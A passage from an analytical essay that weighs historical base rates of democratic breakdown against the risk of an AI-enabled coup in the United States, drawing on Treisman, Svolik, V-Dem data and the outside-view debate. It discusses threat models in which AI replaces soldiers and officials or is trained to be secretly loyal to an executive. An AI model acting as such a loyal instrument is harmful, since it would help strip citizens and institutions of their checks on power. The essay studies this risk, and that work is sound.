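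Weyland reports that each of the changes López and Luna proposed still left the United States looking safe when made separately, and that only some combinations made it look vulnerable. Those combinations depended on classing the country as highly unequal and traditional in its values. In López and Luna's own source for inequality, it fell just below their cutoff of 0.4 on the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality. On values, it crossed from one side of the cutoff to the other between the 2011 and 2017 surveys. Weyland has the stronger argument, but with only six cases of democratic collapse to explain, a few debatable scores can change which combination of conditions appears to matter.

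### From resilient democracies to AI

Treisman and Weyland write about democratic breakdown in general, so the following argument about AI is a reconstruction. Rich, old democracies have survived wars, depressions and leaders who wanted more power than the law gave them. Their wealth gives most people too much to lose from a breakdown. Power is spread among courts, legislatures, local governments, companies and voters, and officials are used to following rules. These countries have also absorbed many inventions that a would-be dictator might have welcomed, including radio, military aircraft, computers and digital surveillance. On this view, they will regulate, buy and argue about AI as they did earlier inventions, and a plotter who uses it will meet the same obstacles as his predecessors.

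Radio is probably the best example for this argument. In Singh's account, plotters capture radio stations, but rich democracies had plenty of stations and hardly any suffered a successful coup. This suggests that conditions in a country matter more than the technology its plotters can use.

The argument also shows how large an effect AI would need to have. Davidson's guess of a 10 percent risk over thirty years is about nine times Treisman's hazard on the Polity threshold. In Treisman's model, raising the American hazard ninefold would take a fall of about 25 percentage points in the annual growth rate. That is roughly the output the United States lost over the four years after 1929, but in a single year. Anyone who expects AI to have a larger effect than that on the survival of democracy should be able to explain why earlier technologies did not.

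### Whether the protective causes would still work

This view depends on the premise that whatever has protected rich democracies will go on protecting them once powerful AI is available. Treisman's statistics cannot establish that premise. He set out to make the best forecast from past patterns and says he was not trying to settle what causes what. Such a forecast can work well as long as the pattern continues, but anyone who expects the pattern to survive a large change needs to know what produced it. Treisman admits that "our uncertainty about the true causes of democratic stability is itself disturbing." Kaufman, who also expects wealth to help American democracy survive, says that the causal links between development and democracy remain unclear.

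Wealth is the best-supported of these protections. In Przeworski and Limongi's account, it makes power less attractive to seize and increases the losses from fighting for it. If AI made a seizure almost certain to succeed (w close to 1) with almost no losses (C close to 0), the condition for keeping to democracy would become V(share) ≥ V(everything), which is false in any country where people prefer more to less, however rich it is. So wealth protects a democracy only as long as seizing power is risky or brings losses. If AI helped defenders as much as plotters, w would not change, and if it made everyone richer, seizing power would become even less attractive. The account also explains little about someone who wants power for its own sake.

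Weyland calls institutions strong when people obey them and they are hard to change. The Constitution would remain hard to amend, but changing which AI systems the executive branch uses takes no amendment. Weyland's second condition could also be met in a new way. If AI brought the government a sudden flood of revenue, a leader could spend it as Chávez spent oil money. And a plotter whose machines did the work of soldiers and officials might not need the mass support that populists need, so Weyland's evidence about populists might not apply to him.

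The spread of power across different bodies looks more durable. American states have considerable control over their own police, budgets and elections, and Kaufman credits this decentralization with helping to stop Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 result. A plotter who controlled the federal government's AI systems would not automatically control those of the states. This protection would weaken if all the states bought their systems from the same few companies, and Davidson thinks the market for the most advanced AI may come to have only one to three.

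The two views most nearly contradict each other on the loyalty of soldiers. Treisman is reassured because Western military leaders do not want a dictatorship, and he says he would worry if that changed. Forethought fears that AI could remove this safeguard without changing any general's mind, by giving a leader an armed force with no political views of its own. Treisman's evidence does not show whether this can happen, but it suggests that it would matter.

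Przeworski and Limongi found that many dictators of rich countries stayed in power for decades, which favours the sceptics. These dictators needed skilled workers and officials, so the need for other people's cooperation may restrain rulers less than Forethought argues. If so, no longer needing that cooperation would change less. The comparison is imperfect, because holding on to power in a dictatorship is different from taking it in a democracy.

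Even a little uncertainty about the premise is a problem for this view. If the hazard is 0.04 percent with the old protections and 2 percent without them, a forecaster can keep the overall risk below 0.1 percent only by putting the chance that the protections have failed at no more than about 3 percent. A sceptic can reply that 2 percent is far too high, since a country could lose some of its defences and still be hard to seize. But then the low estimate would rest on a judgement about what AI can do, and only partly on the 736 years in which no rich democracy fell.

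## The view that the record is a starting point to be corrected

A forecaster can use the record without trusting it completely. She starts with how often democracies like hers have broken down, then raises or lowers that figure to account for what is different about AI. For example, she might start with Treisman's annual hazard of 0.0004 for the United States, based on Polity's threshold. If she assumes that AI will make attempts three times as common but no more likely to succeed, the risk over thirty years is about 3.5 percent. The factor of three may be wrong, but it is explicit, so others can dispute it.

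### The outside view

The psychological case for starting this way comes largely from Daniel Kahneman. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, he describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year of work, he asked each member how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum design, how similar teams had done. Fox recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Until then, Fox had not connected any of this with his own forecast, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. The team took eight more years to finish.

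Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the team's approach the inside view because its members reasoned from the details of their own project. The outside view starts from the statistics of similar cases. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect those statistics, so their plans and scenarios make them too optimistic.

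People who treat the record of coups and breakdowns as a starting point are following Kahneman's later account of the outside view, which takes the details of a case into account, as the original version did not. He calls the base rate a baseline prediction, the best guess for someone who knows only what category a case belongs to, and treats the details as reasons to adjust it. Someone guessing the height of a woman in New York, for example, would start from the average for women in the city, then guess higher on learning that her son is the starting center of his school's basketball team.

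Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and doesn't offer the textbook as proof. He argues that a plan can fail in many ways, most of them too unlikely to foresee one by one, and that past cases include the effects of all of them. A plot to seize a state is also a plan, so anyone who writes one out step by step will probably miss many of the ways it could fail, such as an accomplice who talks. They may also miss other routes to the same result, which would make their estimate too low. A count of past seizures avoids both mistakes, but only for the routes that were open in the past.

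### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

The best evidence from politics comes from forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community, began to sponsor in 2010. Thousands of people put probabilities on questions about world events. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 95 percent to an event that happens scores 0.0025, and someone who gives it 50 percent scores 0.25.

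Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a training course of less than an hour that taught people, among other things, to look for a reference class. Over four years of tournaments, it improved scores by 6 to 11 percent compared with a control group. The organizers assigned people to the course at random, so it probably caused the improvement. But the course also covered averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of base rates. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, reports that a different course, on thinking through scenarios, helped about as much. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, also list training as only one of five reasons for their team's success, along with finding talented people, putting them in teams, grouping the best together,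 and combining the forecasts with new algorithms.

In a more direct test, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, trained a program to recognize written explanations that used a reference class, then compared its scores with the forecasters' accuracy. The correlation was 0.18 among 485 people in a 2019 tournament. In an earlier set of tournaments it was 0.32, the highest for any feature of the explanations they measured. Statistically, the use of reference classes accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in accuracy in the 2019 tournament and 10 percent in the earlier ones. Some of this correlation may arise because careful people are more likely both to look up base rates and to forecast well for other reasons.

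Karvetski and colleagues found that another trait, weighing opposing arguments, predicted accuracy about as well, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. This fits better with starting from a base rate and correcting it than with using the base rate alone.

The questions were very different from a question about AI and the survival of democracy. In the 2019 tournament, 70 percent were about politics or international relations, but the average question was open for only 97 days. Forecasters had to predict, for example, whether the president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo would appoint a prime minister by the end of July, whether Hong Kong's chief executive, Carrie Lam, would suffer a serious disruption to her leadership by the end of November, and whether North Korea would launch a missile of medium or longer range that summer. On the missile question, one forecaster speculated about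 Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017.

These are questions about familiar kinds of event, and forecasters soon learned the answers. Nobody can score a thirty-year forecast about AI and coups in that way. There is some evidence that the method can be used for less familiar cases. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association recommended it in 2005 for "non-routine projects". But planners can compare even an unusual bridge with many other bridges.

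### Hand-picked cases

Treisman's defence of the data is simpler. He accepts that patterns may change, but points out that people who call democracy fragile also argue from past cases, though theirs are "selected and usually analyzed in small sets." Commentators who compare the United States with Weimar Germany or Allende's Chile, for example, are using the record too. He would rather use all of it, and offers his forecast as a benchmark for judging such claims. Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, add that Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany are notorious because they were so exceptional.

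A made-up example shows how much the choice of cases can matter. Suppose that 1 percent of country-years end in breakdown, and that severe polarization is present in 90 percent of the years that end in breakdown and 30 percent of all others. Someone who reads only about failed democracies will find polarization almost every time. But out of 10,000 country-years, 90 have polarization and a breakdown, while 2,970 have polarization and no breakdown. The risk in a polarized year is 90 out of 3,060, or about 3 percent. In other years it is 10 out of 6,940, or about 0.14 percent. The risk is about twenty times higher in polarized years, but democracy still survives about 97 out of 100 of them. Treisman notes that polarization has been common throughout American history, and that the parties' cooperation after the Second World War was unusual.

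Treisman's reply works well against anyone who argues only that today resembles 1932. It is weaker against Forethought, which argues mainly from a mechanism, the replacement of people by machines. A mechanism can be real even if it has never operated before. But Forethought also uses past cases to show that the need for cooperation protected democracies, and his complaint applies there, because a few refusals by soldiers and officials can't show how often refusal made the difference.

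*Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* criticizes political science for moving away from deep historical analysis. A historian who studies a few cases closely might notice a danger that no variable in Treisman's models measures. But to estimate how likely that danger is to lead to a coup or democratic breakdown, she would have to know how often it was present and neither followed.

### Where else a prior could come from

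Someone who considers both Treisman's data and the commentators' analogies irrelevant to AI still needs a prior, the probability they start from before weighing the particular evidence. Even if they refuse to state one, their decisions will imply it. If a successful seizure would do a thousand times as much harm as a safeguard costs, buying the safeguard makes sense when it lowers the probability of a seizure by more than 0.1 percentage points. A government that declines to buy it because of its cost is acting as though the reduction is smaller than that.

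Not knowing how likely a seizure is doesn't justify starting at even odds, because it gives no reason to choose one period for those odds over another. An even chance over thirty years means a chance of about 2.3 percent a year, while an even chance every year makes a seizure almost certain within ten years.

A prior could also come from intuition. But if Treisman is right that people judge an event likely when they can easily picture it, the hand-picked cases will influence their intuitions without anyone noticing. Asking experts doesn't solve this, because they need a prior too. Even Davidson's step-by-step guesses depend on history, because he presumably had to think about how powerful people have behaved before to judge whether executives would train AI to be secretly loyal to them.

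The economist Robin Hanson (2005) suggested finding a prior for an event that resembles nothing else by collecting past predictions of events that people had called unprecedented and counting how many came true. He made the suggestion in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about when AI would arrive. Yudkowsky answered that if no reference class is immediately obvious, you can't make one up and call the result an outside view.

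Yudkowsky has a point about the label, and Hanson's class would be hard to build. Someone would have to decide which predictions counted, and most of them would have nothing to do with coups. But the objection leaves the forecaster without a starting probability, and her choice of one matters a great deal when the evidence is limited. Suppose she finds evidence that is five times as likely to appear if a seizure is coming as if none is. Her estimate should rise to about 5 percent if she started at 1 percent, and to about 36 percent if she started at 10 percent.

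### What the label covers

The evidence for base rates supports one specific practice, forecasting from a reference class. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021), who forecasts the development of AI, complains that people now use the term “outside view” for many other practices. His list, drawn from his memory of hundreds of conversations, includes extending a trend, averaging the results of several methods, deferring to the majority of experts, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He put one well-known model of AI progress on both this list and his inside-view list. His impression was that only about a fifth of the uses of “outside view” he heard involved a reference class.

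He mainly worries that people give these practices the credibility that only reference classes have earned. Someone who says that an AI-enabled coup is unlikely "on the outside view" might mean that Treisman's models give a low hazard, that the idea sounds far-fetched, or that most political scientists don't worry about it. The tournaments provide some support for the first way of reasoning but none for distrusting ideas because they sound strange.

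Kokotajlo says he loves reference classes. One of his examples of proper use is earlier work by Davidson, who used four of them to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. He wants people to say which method they are using, and to reserve the term "reference class" for large samples of closely similar cases and call anything else an analogy. Treisman's 3,656 country-years are a large sample for estimating ordinary democratic breakdown. It is much less clear that they are similar enough to a seizure carried out with AI, so by Kokotajlo's standard they might be only an analogy.

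A critical reviewer of the post disagreed with Kokotajlo more about vocabulary than about forecasting. The reviewer replied that misuse is a poor reason to give up a useful term, and that asking people what they mean by it would be enough. Kokotajlo called that suggestion very sensible but stood by his own.

Kokotajlo also quotes someone who told him that any attempt to understand the takeoff of artificial general intelligence must use the outside view, since nobody has ever seen one. He thinks this is backwards, because past cases would help most if there had already been many takeoffs. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the early experiments in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. In one, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they had with similar work in the past. Yudkowsky argues that a student's next essay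 is the same kind of case as the earlier ones, but the rise of self-improving AI is not, so there he prefers to reason about causes and make weak, vague predictions.

The tournament questions were less routine than homework essays but less novel than AI. They varied widely, and some were about events that many people had thought too unusual to assign probabilities to, so base rates seem to help with more than homework. But this evidence doesn't show that base rates would help with a technology that might change how coups work. Yudkowsky also gives no evidence that reasoning about causes predicts such events any better.

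Yudkowsky objects more strongly to people who use a reference class to end the argument by suggesting that, once someone has a figure from past cases, considering further reasons will only make it worse. Hanson, one of the people he criticized, replied that he had never meant to stop the discussion. A forecaster who treats the record as a starting point can agree with Yudkowsky here, because she expects to hear more arguments.

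### What this view concedes

Such a forecaster agrees with Forethought that past frequencies set no upper limit on the risk, and that facts about AI could justify a large correction, perhaps one that far outweighs the starting point. The earlier formula, (1 − q) × h₁ + q × h₂, shows how this can happen, where q is the probability that machines can already replace the people a seizure needs, h₁ is 0.0004 and h₂ is 0.02. If q is 1 percent, about two-thirds of the total comes from h₁, the part estimated from history. If q is 50 percent, only about 2 percent does, and doubling h₁ would barely change the total. Someone who expects machines to be able to replace those people soon will get most of her estimate from h₂, for which no direct data exist.

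She also accepts that a low risk of breakdown does not make lesser damage unlikely. Treisman himself considers an erosion in the quality of American democracy quite plausible, according to Stanford FSI's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, a summary of one of his talks. Weaker checks would also make it easier for a president to choose whom the government's AI obeys.

She concedes to the sceptics that the estimate for a rich, old democracy should start low, and that anyone who wants a higher one should give a reason and a rough size for its effect, not just a detailed story about how a coup might unfold. But she argues that sceptics who keep the low estimate after hearing that AI might replace soldiers are claiming that the right correction is close to zero, and that they need an argument for that too.

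## Is it true that consolidated democracies do not fall?

In 2018, Treisman wrote on Good Authority that no democracy with an income per person above $22,000 had ever failed. In his 2021 draft the limit is about $26,000, because Hungary had failed in the meantime by two of his codings. People who think an AI-enabled coup is implausible in the United States rely heavily on limits like this. How strongly the limits support that view depends on whether wealth and age make a democracy safe, or are only traits of the democracies that happen to have lasted.

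### Safe democracies and lucky ones

Observers usually call a democracy consolidated when it is old and rich, and a democracy can only become old if it does not fall. If it later falls, they can always conclude that it was never consolidated. According to the Lexical Index, Venezuela had been a democracy for 51 years before its breakdown in 2008, but few people now think of it as a consolidated democracy that fell. When "consolidated" is used this way, the claim that consolidated democracies do not fall is true by definition, so it cannot be used for prediction.

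Forecasters can test the rule if they judge consolidation only by how long a country has been democratic, which they can look up in advance. Older democracies fall less often. By Treisman's count, 73 percent of the breakdowns in the Polity data occurred in countries that had been democratic for less than twenty years and had incomes below $10,000. This may be because democracies grow stronger with practice, or because the weak ones fall early, leaving the strong ones.

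A made-up example shows how weak democracies falling early could produce the whole pattern. Suppose 1,000 democracies begin in the same year. Of these, 300 can never fall, and each of the other 700 has a 4 percent chance of falling every year. The average risk across the group starts at 2.8 percent a year. After fifty years, only about 91 of the vulnerable democracies remain, and the average risk is 0.9 percent. After a hundred years, about 12 remain, and it is 0.15 percent. Age strongly predicts safety in this example, although no country has become safer.

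The political scientist Milan Svolik built a statistical model around this distinction in *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (2008). In simplified form, the share of democracies still standing after t years is

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × U(t),

where π is the share that are immune and U(t) is the share of the vulnerable ones that have survived so far. The probability that a survivor is immune is π divided by S(t). In the example, that is 49 percent after twenty years and 96 percent after a hundred. Svolik estimated the two parts together, so that a trait such as income could affect whether a democracy was immune, when a vulnerable one would fall, or both.

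Svolik found that economic development, the type of executive and the kind of preceding dictatorship affect whether a democracy consolidates, but not how soon an unconsolidated one falls. Recessions do affect the timing. He also concluded that earlier studies had understated the danger to young democracies and overstated the danger to old ones, and that many existing democracies had consolidated. These findings support the view that the United States is safe. Treisman's Weibull models give every democracy some risk in every year, so if Svolik is right, even an annual risk of 0.0004 may be too high.

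But the model estimates immunity indirectly, from the lack of late failures, which would look much the same if old democracies had a tiny risk of failing instead of none. The estimate also covers only the dangers that those countries faced.

Svolik's later work, from 2015, weakens the reassurance about leaders already in office. He looked for an age at which the risk of breakdown drops sharply and stays low, treating coups and incumbent takeovers separately. He found such a drop for coups, which Treisman describes as a dramatic improvement in a democracy's odds after about twenty years, but not for incumbent takeovers. Treisman's own estimates do not show this contrast. In the Polity data, longer experience of democracy is associated with a lower risk of both kinds of breakdown, though the estimated effect is larger for coups. In the Freedom House data, it is associated with a lower risk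 of incumbent takeover, but the estimate for coups is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Luck may also partly explain why American democracy has survived. V-Dem counts the United States as a democracy only from 1921, and with that start date Treisman's model puts its annual risk of breakdown as high as one in eight during the 1930s. A country that faced that risk for five years would have about an even chance of remaining a democracy. Those years of democratic experience now lower the model's estimate of the risk to the United States.

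### Whether wealth protects democracy

Przeworski and Limongi took their figures to mean that wealth helps democracies survive, but democracy could also make countries richer. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20 percent in the long run. If so, old democracies are rich partly because they have been democracies for a long time. This probably explains little of the pattern. In Treisman's Polity model, a 20 percent higher income goes with a hazard only about 11 percent lower, and the incomes he compares differ by much more than 20 percent.

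A hidden third factor behind both prosperity and democracy is harder to dismiss. In *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* (2009), Acemoglu and three co-authors compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything permanent about it, such as its colonial past. With that removed, they found no link between a country's income and its chance of moving to or from democracy. They suggested that turning points long ago had put some countries on a path to both prosperity and democracy and others on a path to neither.

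If they are right, American democracy is safe because of its history, and its wealth is a by-product. A forecaster who expects nothing to change doesn't need to know whether the country's history or its wealth protects it, because it has both. The difference matters if AI makes the whole country much richer, since on this account the extra wealth would add no protection.

However, countries that were democracies throughout contribute little to this kind of test because their regime never changed, and they are the countries whose safety is in question. The finding therefore shows that getting richer did not reliably protect countries that switched between democracy and dictatorship, but it is weaker evidence about why Sweden stayed a democracy.

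Carles Boix and Susan Stokes raised a different objection to Przeworski and Limongi in *Endogenous Democratization* (2003). Using data from the mid-nineteenth century onwards, they found that economic development does make dictatorships more likely to become democracies, which Przeworski and Limongi had doubted. Przeworski and Limongi's data began in 1950, by which time many rich countries had already become democracies, so their sample included few rich dictatorships.

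That starting date also affects the finding about survival, because it excludes the collapse of democracy in Germany, Italy and Austria between the wars but includes West Germany's later decades, which support the rule. Even so, the link between income and survival does not depend on it, because Treisman finds the same link in Polity data that go back to the early 1800s.

He has more trouble separating income from other traits. When he added state capacity, income inequality and oil revenue to his models, he could no longer detect a protective effect of income on any of the codings. In the Polity data, stronger state capacity went with a much lower hazard instead, so rich countries may be safe because their governments function well. But the larger models cover far fewer country-years (2,089 instead of 3,656 for Polity), and state capacity and income are so closely correlated (0.86, where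 1 is a perfect correlation) that their effects are hard to distinguish.

Latin America gives a further reason for caution. Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán found no link between development and democratic survival in the twenty countries they studied. When Treisman dropped Argentina and Uruguay, he found a strong protective effect of income among the other eighteen, and he concludes that these two countries are outliers. But both were relatively developed countries where democracy failed anyway, and removing the cases that contradict a pattern will usually make it look stronger.

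Treisman cites studies that try to isolate the effect of income by using outside influences on it, including Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone's work on rainfall. That study mostly shows droughts opening the way to democracy in African dictatorships, so it provides little evidence that wealth protects an old democracy.

### A limit that moves

The limits also depend on which coding of democracy one uses. Treisman's 2021 draft gives these records, in 2011 prices and without breakdowns caused by foreign occupation:

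| Coding | Highest income at a breakdown | Longest time as a democracy before a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Polity | $22,000 (Malaysia, 2014) | 52 years (Greece, 1915) |
| V-Dem, electoral or liberal democracy | $26,000 (Hungary, 2018) | 43 years (India, 2019) |
| V-Dem, liberal democracy only | $25,000 (Poland, 2016) | 44 years (Portugal, 2020) |
| Freedom House | $26,000 (Hungary, 2018) | Not calculated |
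| Lexical Index | $19,000 (Turkey, 2018) | 51 years (Venezuela, 2008) |

The 2018 article on Good Authority doesn't specify the price base for its $22,000 figure. In the later draft, Malaysia holds the Polity record at the same figure, so the two probably use the same prices and the rise to $26,000 probably reflects a real event. The article named Hungary, which later set the new record, and Poland as backsliders that get generous news coverage while democratic gains elsewhere go unnoticed.

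A limit of this kind is the highest value seen so far, so new cases can only raise it. Economic growth also pushes up the income limit, because democracies that fall later tend to be richer in absolute terms. Argentina's income in 1975 was roughly $13,000 in 2011 prices, half of Hungary's in 2018. Every income record in the table dates from 2014 or later. The age limit, however, fell from 65 years in the 2018 article to 52 in the draft, perhaps because the draft leaves out occupied countries such as France, which had been a democracy since the 1870s when Germany invaded.

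How far the United States stands above the limit also depends on how incomes are adjusted for prices. Treisman puts American income in 2018 at $55,000, about twice Hungary's. Kaufman's figures in *Democratic Resilience in the United States* put it at about three and a half times Hungary's. His figures appear to use market exchange rates, which make countries with low prices look poorer than they are. He compares them with a threshold that Przeworski and Limongi had adjusted for price differences, so he probably overstates the margin of safety.

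Treisman classified five of the breakdowns in the table, those in Malaysia, Hungary, Turkey, Greece and Venezuela, as takeovers by people already in power. On this evidence, wealth and age have protected democracies better from soldiers than from their own leaders, which agrees with Svolik.

Events since 2021 may also have broken the age limit. Nord and colleagues describe Mauritius as one of the most enduring democracies in Africa, but class it as an electoral autocracy from 2023. Mauritius became independent in 1968, so it could have been a democracy for up to 55 years by then. It was a borderline case, and it regained its status as a democracy in 2025 after voters changed the government.

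### The cases Treisman leaves out

Germany's invasions in 1940 ended democracy in Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and France, several of them old and prosperous by the standards of the time. Treisman is right to leave these cases out of a forecast about seizures from within, because they don't show whether the countries' own officials and soldiers would have resisted a plot.

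France in 1958 is less clear. Army officers in Algeria rebelled and threatened to move on Paris, and the parliament handed power to General de Gaulle. Polity records a breakdown, but Treisman leaves the case out of his count of how democracies end because de Gaulle's arrival fits none of his categories. France's income was well below $22,000 a head at the time, so the case doesn't contradict the income limit. But soldiers did force a change of regime in a large, established Western democracy, which stayed democratic largely because of what de Gaulle chose to do next.

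Polity's downgrade of the United States in 2020 affects the limits far more. If it counted as a breakdown, the richest democracy to fall in Polity's data would have an income of about $55,000 instead of $22,000, and the oldest would be about 220 years old instead of 52. Treisman rejects the downgrade as inconsistent, pointing out that Polity scored constraints on the American president as low as those in Russia under Putin and lower than those in Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe. Polity had left the American score at its maximum during the anti-communist purges after 1947, when about 2,700 federal workers lost their jobs and 12,000 resigned. Treisman thinks the aftermath of the 2020 election could equally show that the checks worked, since state officials resisted Trump and courts rejected his claims dozens of times.

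He concedes that the downgrade could be correct and that a very rare event did happen. How likely that is depends on how common we think breakdowns are to begin with. Suppose coders wrongly record a breakdown once in every 500 country-years. If the true hazard is 0.04 percent a year, a recorded American breakdown has about a 17 percent chance of being real. If the hazard is 1 percent a year, the chance is about 83 percent. It would therefore be circular for a sceptic to reject the coding because a breakdown is so improbable, and then cite the lack of breakdowns as evidence that it is improbable. Treisman's complaint about inconsistent standards doesn't rely on this reasoning.

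The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces the Polity data, restored the American score to 8 for 2021. In 2025 it posted a notice on its website that the United States had gone through a presidential coup and was no longer a democracy, with an eight-point drop in its score. Anyone who found the 2020 decision inconsistent will want to check this one against the team's past practice too, but two downgrades within a few years are harder to dismiss than one.

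### What V-Dem found in 2026

V-Dem's experts give a less drastic assessment. In March 2026, Nord and colleagues reported that the United States had lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than fifty years. On V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, the country scored 0.79 in 2023, 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. The drop in 2025 was the largest one-year fall in the American data, which start in 1789. The country's rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries within a year.

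Much of the fall comes from declining freedom of expression and Congress's failure to check the president. The score for Congress's checks on the president dropped from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year. V-Dem still classes the country as an electoral democracy, and its Electoral Democracy Index fell less, from 0.84 to 0.74. According to research that Treisman cites, the line that common yes-or-no measures draw between democracies and other regimes falls at around 0.40 on this index, well below the country's score.

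However, V-Dem's experts reassess elections only in election years, so the electoral score for 2025 still reflects the 2024 vote, which they judged free and fair. Their next reassessment will cover the midterms of November 2026. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) names a bill then before the Senate as a threat to the country's remaining status as a democracy, because it would require documentary proof of citizenship to register to vote. The article quotes an estimate that 52 percent of registered voters have no valid passport in their current legal name.

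The rule that consolidated democracies do not fall has failed for liberal democracy. By Treisman's count, the United States had been a liberal democracy since about 1968, so it lost that status after roughly 57 years. Until then, the longest a country had been a liberal democracy before losing that status was 44 years. Israel, another rich country, lost it in 2023.

Some of the reported decline in democracy may reflect a change in how experts judge it. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng tracked indicators that require minimal judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, but could not rule out that leaders were weakening democracy in ways that only judgement can detect. V-Dem researchers replied that the supposedly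 objective measures also involve choices and cover only part of democracy.

The fall in the American score is hard to explain by experts becoming more pessimistic in general. In a commentary printed with the report by Nord and colleagues, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators note that the liberal scores of 175 out of 179 countries did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025. If experts everywhere had become gloomier, they should have marked down far more countries. The investigators call the lines between V-Dem's categories arbitrary and think the report overstates the global decline, but they describe the American fall as "the big story."

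A bias specific to the United States is still possible. V-Dem reports that 61 percent of its experts were born in or live in the main country they assess, and 77 percent have a doctorate. Many of those who score the United States probably work at American universities, which the administration has put under heavy financial pressure. They would have first-hand knowledge of that pressure and a personal stake in it. The kind of evidence Little and Meng use can't yet settle whether the scores are biased, because the alleged damage is to congressional oversight and press freedom, and the party then in power lost the last presidential election.

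Expert judgement can also make the evidence for resilience look stronger than it is. Treisman declined to use V-Dem's polarization scores, partly because experts who know that a democracy collapsed will tend to remember it as divided. But his V-Dem models use the experts' democracy score for the previous year to predict breakdown. If hindsight lowered the scores of democracies that were about to fall, the models exaggerate how different those countries were from the survivors.

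### Erosion and breakdown

Kaufman defends the rule by arguing that it was never about erosion. In *Democratic Resilience in the United States* he accepts that rich democracies can backslide, but his test is whether elections still give the opposition a reasonable chance of replacing the government. No country as rich as the United States has clearly failed that test. He expects wealth to go on helping, because rich societies have larger middle classes, more varied businesses and bigger cities, all of which are associated with democratic survival. Nord and colleagues give him some support, finding that countries have reversed about 70 percent of recent episodes of autocratization, often around the first election after the decline began. Kaufman is gloomier about what follows, since few countries that recovered have regained their earlier quality of democracy.

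His distinction is fair, and Przeworski and Limongi also wrote about the end of democracy, not its quality. But one year is too short to show that American democracy will survive its decline in quality. V-Dem classified Hungary as a democracy for eight years after Viktor Orbán returned to power in 2010. Nord and colleagues estimate that the American score fell as far in one year as Hungary's did in about four.

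The defence also covers only part of what an AI-enabled seizure would involve. A president who wanted machines that obeyed only him would first have to get past Congress, the courts and the civil service, and he could do so while elections continued. Wealth has not reliably protected those checks. The evidence supports only a narrower rule. Apart from Polity's disputed ratings of the United States, none of Treisman's codings shows people inside the state ending competitive elections in a democracy with an income above about $26,000. A forecaster can give that a good deal of weight when estimating the risk of a coup by soldiers, and somewhat less when estimating the risk from a leader already in office.

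## What can be inferred from few cases in a changing world

Rich, old democracies have hardly ever fallen. Their long run of safe years is evidence that the risk is low, because such a run would be unlikely if the risk were high. The strength of that evidence depends on how many independent observations those years amount to and on whether future years will resemble them.

### No breakdowns in 1,076 years

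In August 2020 the political scientist Andrew Little wrote on Twitter that major democratic backsliding in the United States would almost certainly not happen. He argued that the countries where it had happened were far poorer and had not been consolidated democracies for nearly as long. Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a blog post written in reply, uses a dataset that Little recommended, which starts in 1946. In it, a new democracy had about a 25 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship within ten years. But none of the 25 democracies that passed the age of 50 broke down in the 1,076 country-years they spent beyond that age.

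The observed frequency is zero, which makes a poor forecast, since nobody thinks a breakdown is impossible. It is more useful to ask how high the hazard could be before such a clean record became hard to believe. If the hazard is h and the years are independent of one another, the probability of 1,076 safe years is (1 − h)^1076. The usual 95 percent interval leaves out a 2.5 percent chance at each end, so its upper limit is the h that solves

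(1 − h)^1076 = 0.025.

The answer is 0.0034, or 0.34 percent a year. Over thirty years that comes to about 10 percent.

A single best estimate needs a starting assumption as well. The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats every value of h between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the outset. After n safe years, each value keeps a weight of (1 − h)^n. The average of h under those weights, with both integrals running from 0 to 1, is

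∫ h(1 − h)^n dh ÷ ∫ (1 − h)^n dh = 1/(n + 2).

With 1,076 safe years, the estimate is 1/1,078, or about 0.09 percent a year and about 3 percent over thirty years. Treisman's estimate of 0.04 percent, which uses Polity's threshold, is lower but easily compatible with this. Davidson's estimate of 10 percent for an AI-enabled coup within thirty years is right at the upper limit, so the clean record alone neither rules it out nor supports it.

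A single breakdown in the 1,076 years would double the estimate to 2/1,078, or 0.19 percent. Polity records one in Greece after 52 years of democracy, and the Lexical Index records one in Venezuela after 51. A dispute over how to code one country can therefore change the estimate as much as centuries of safe years.

Sorting democracies by income gives a similar estimate. Przeworski (2021), in *The US 2020 Election and Learning from History*, counts 40 democracies since the 1970s with incomes above Argentina's in 1976. Together they lasted about 1,300 years, and on his coding only Thailand's collapsed, in 2014. The same method gives a 2/1,302, or 0.15 percent, chance of collapse per year.

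### Why the years are not independent

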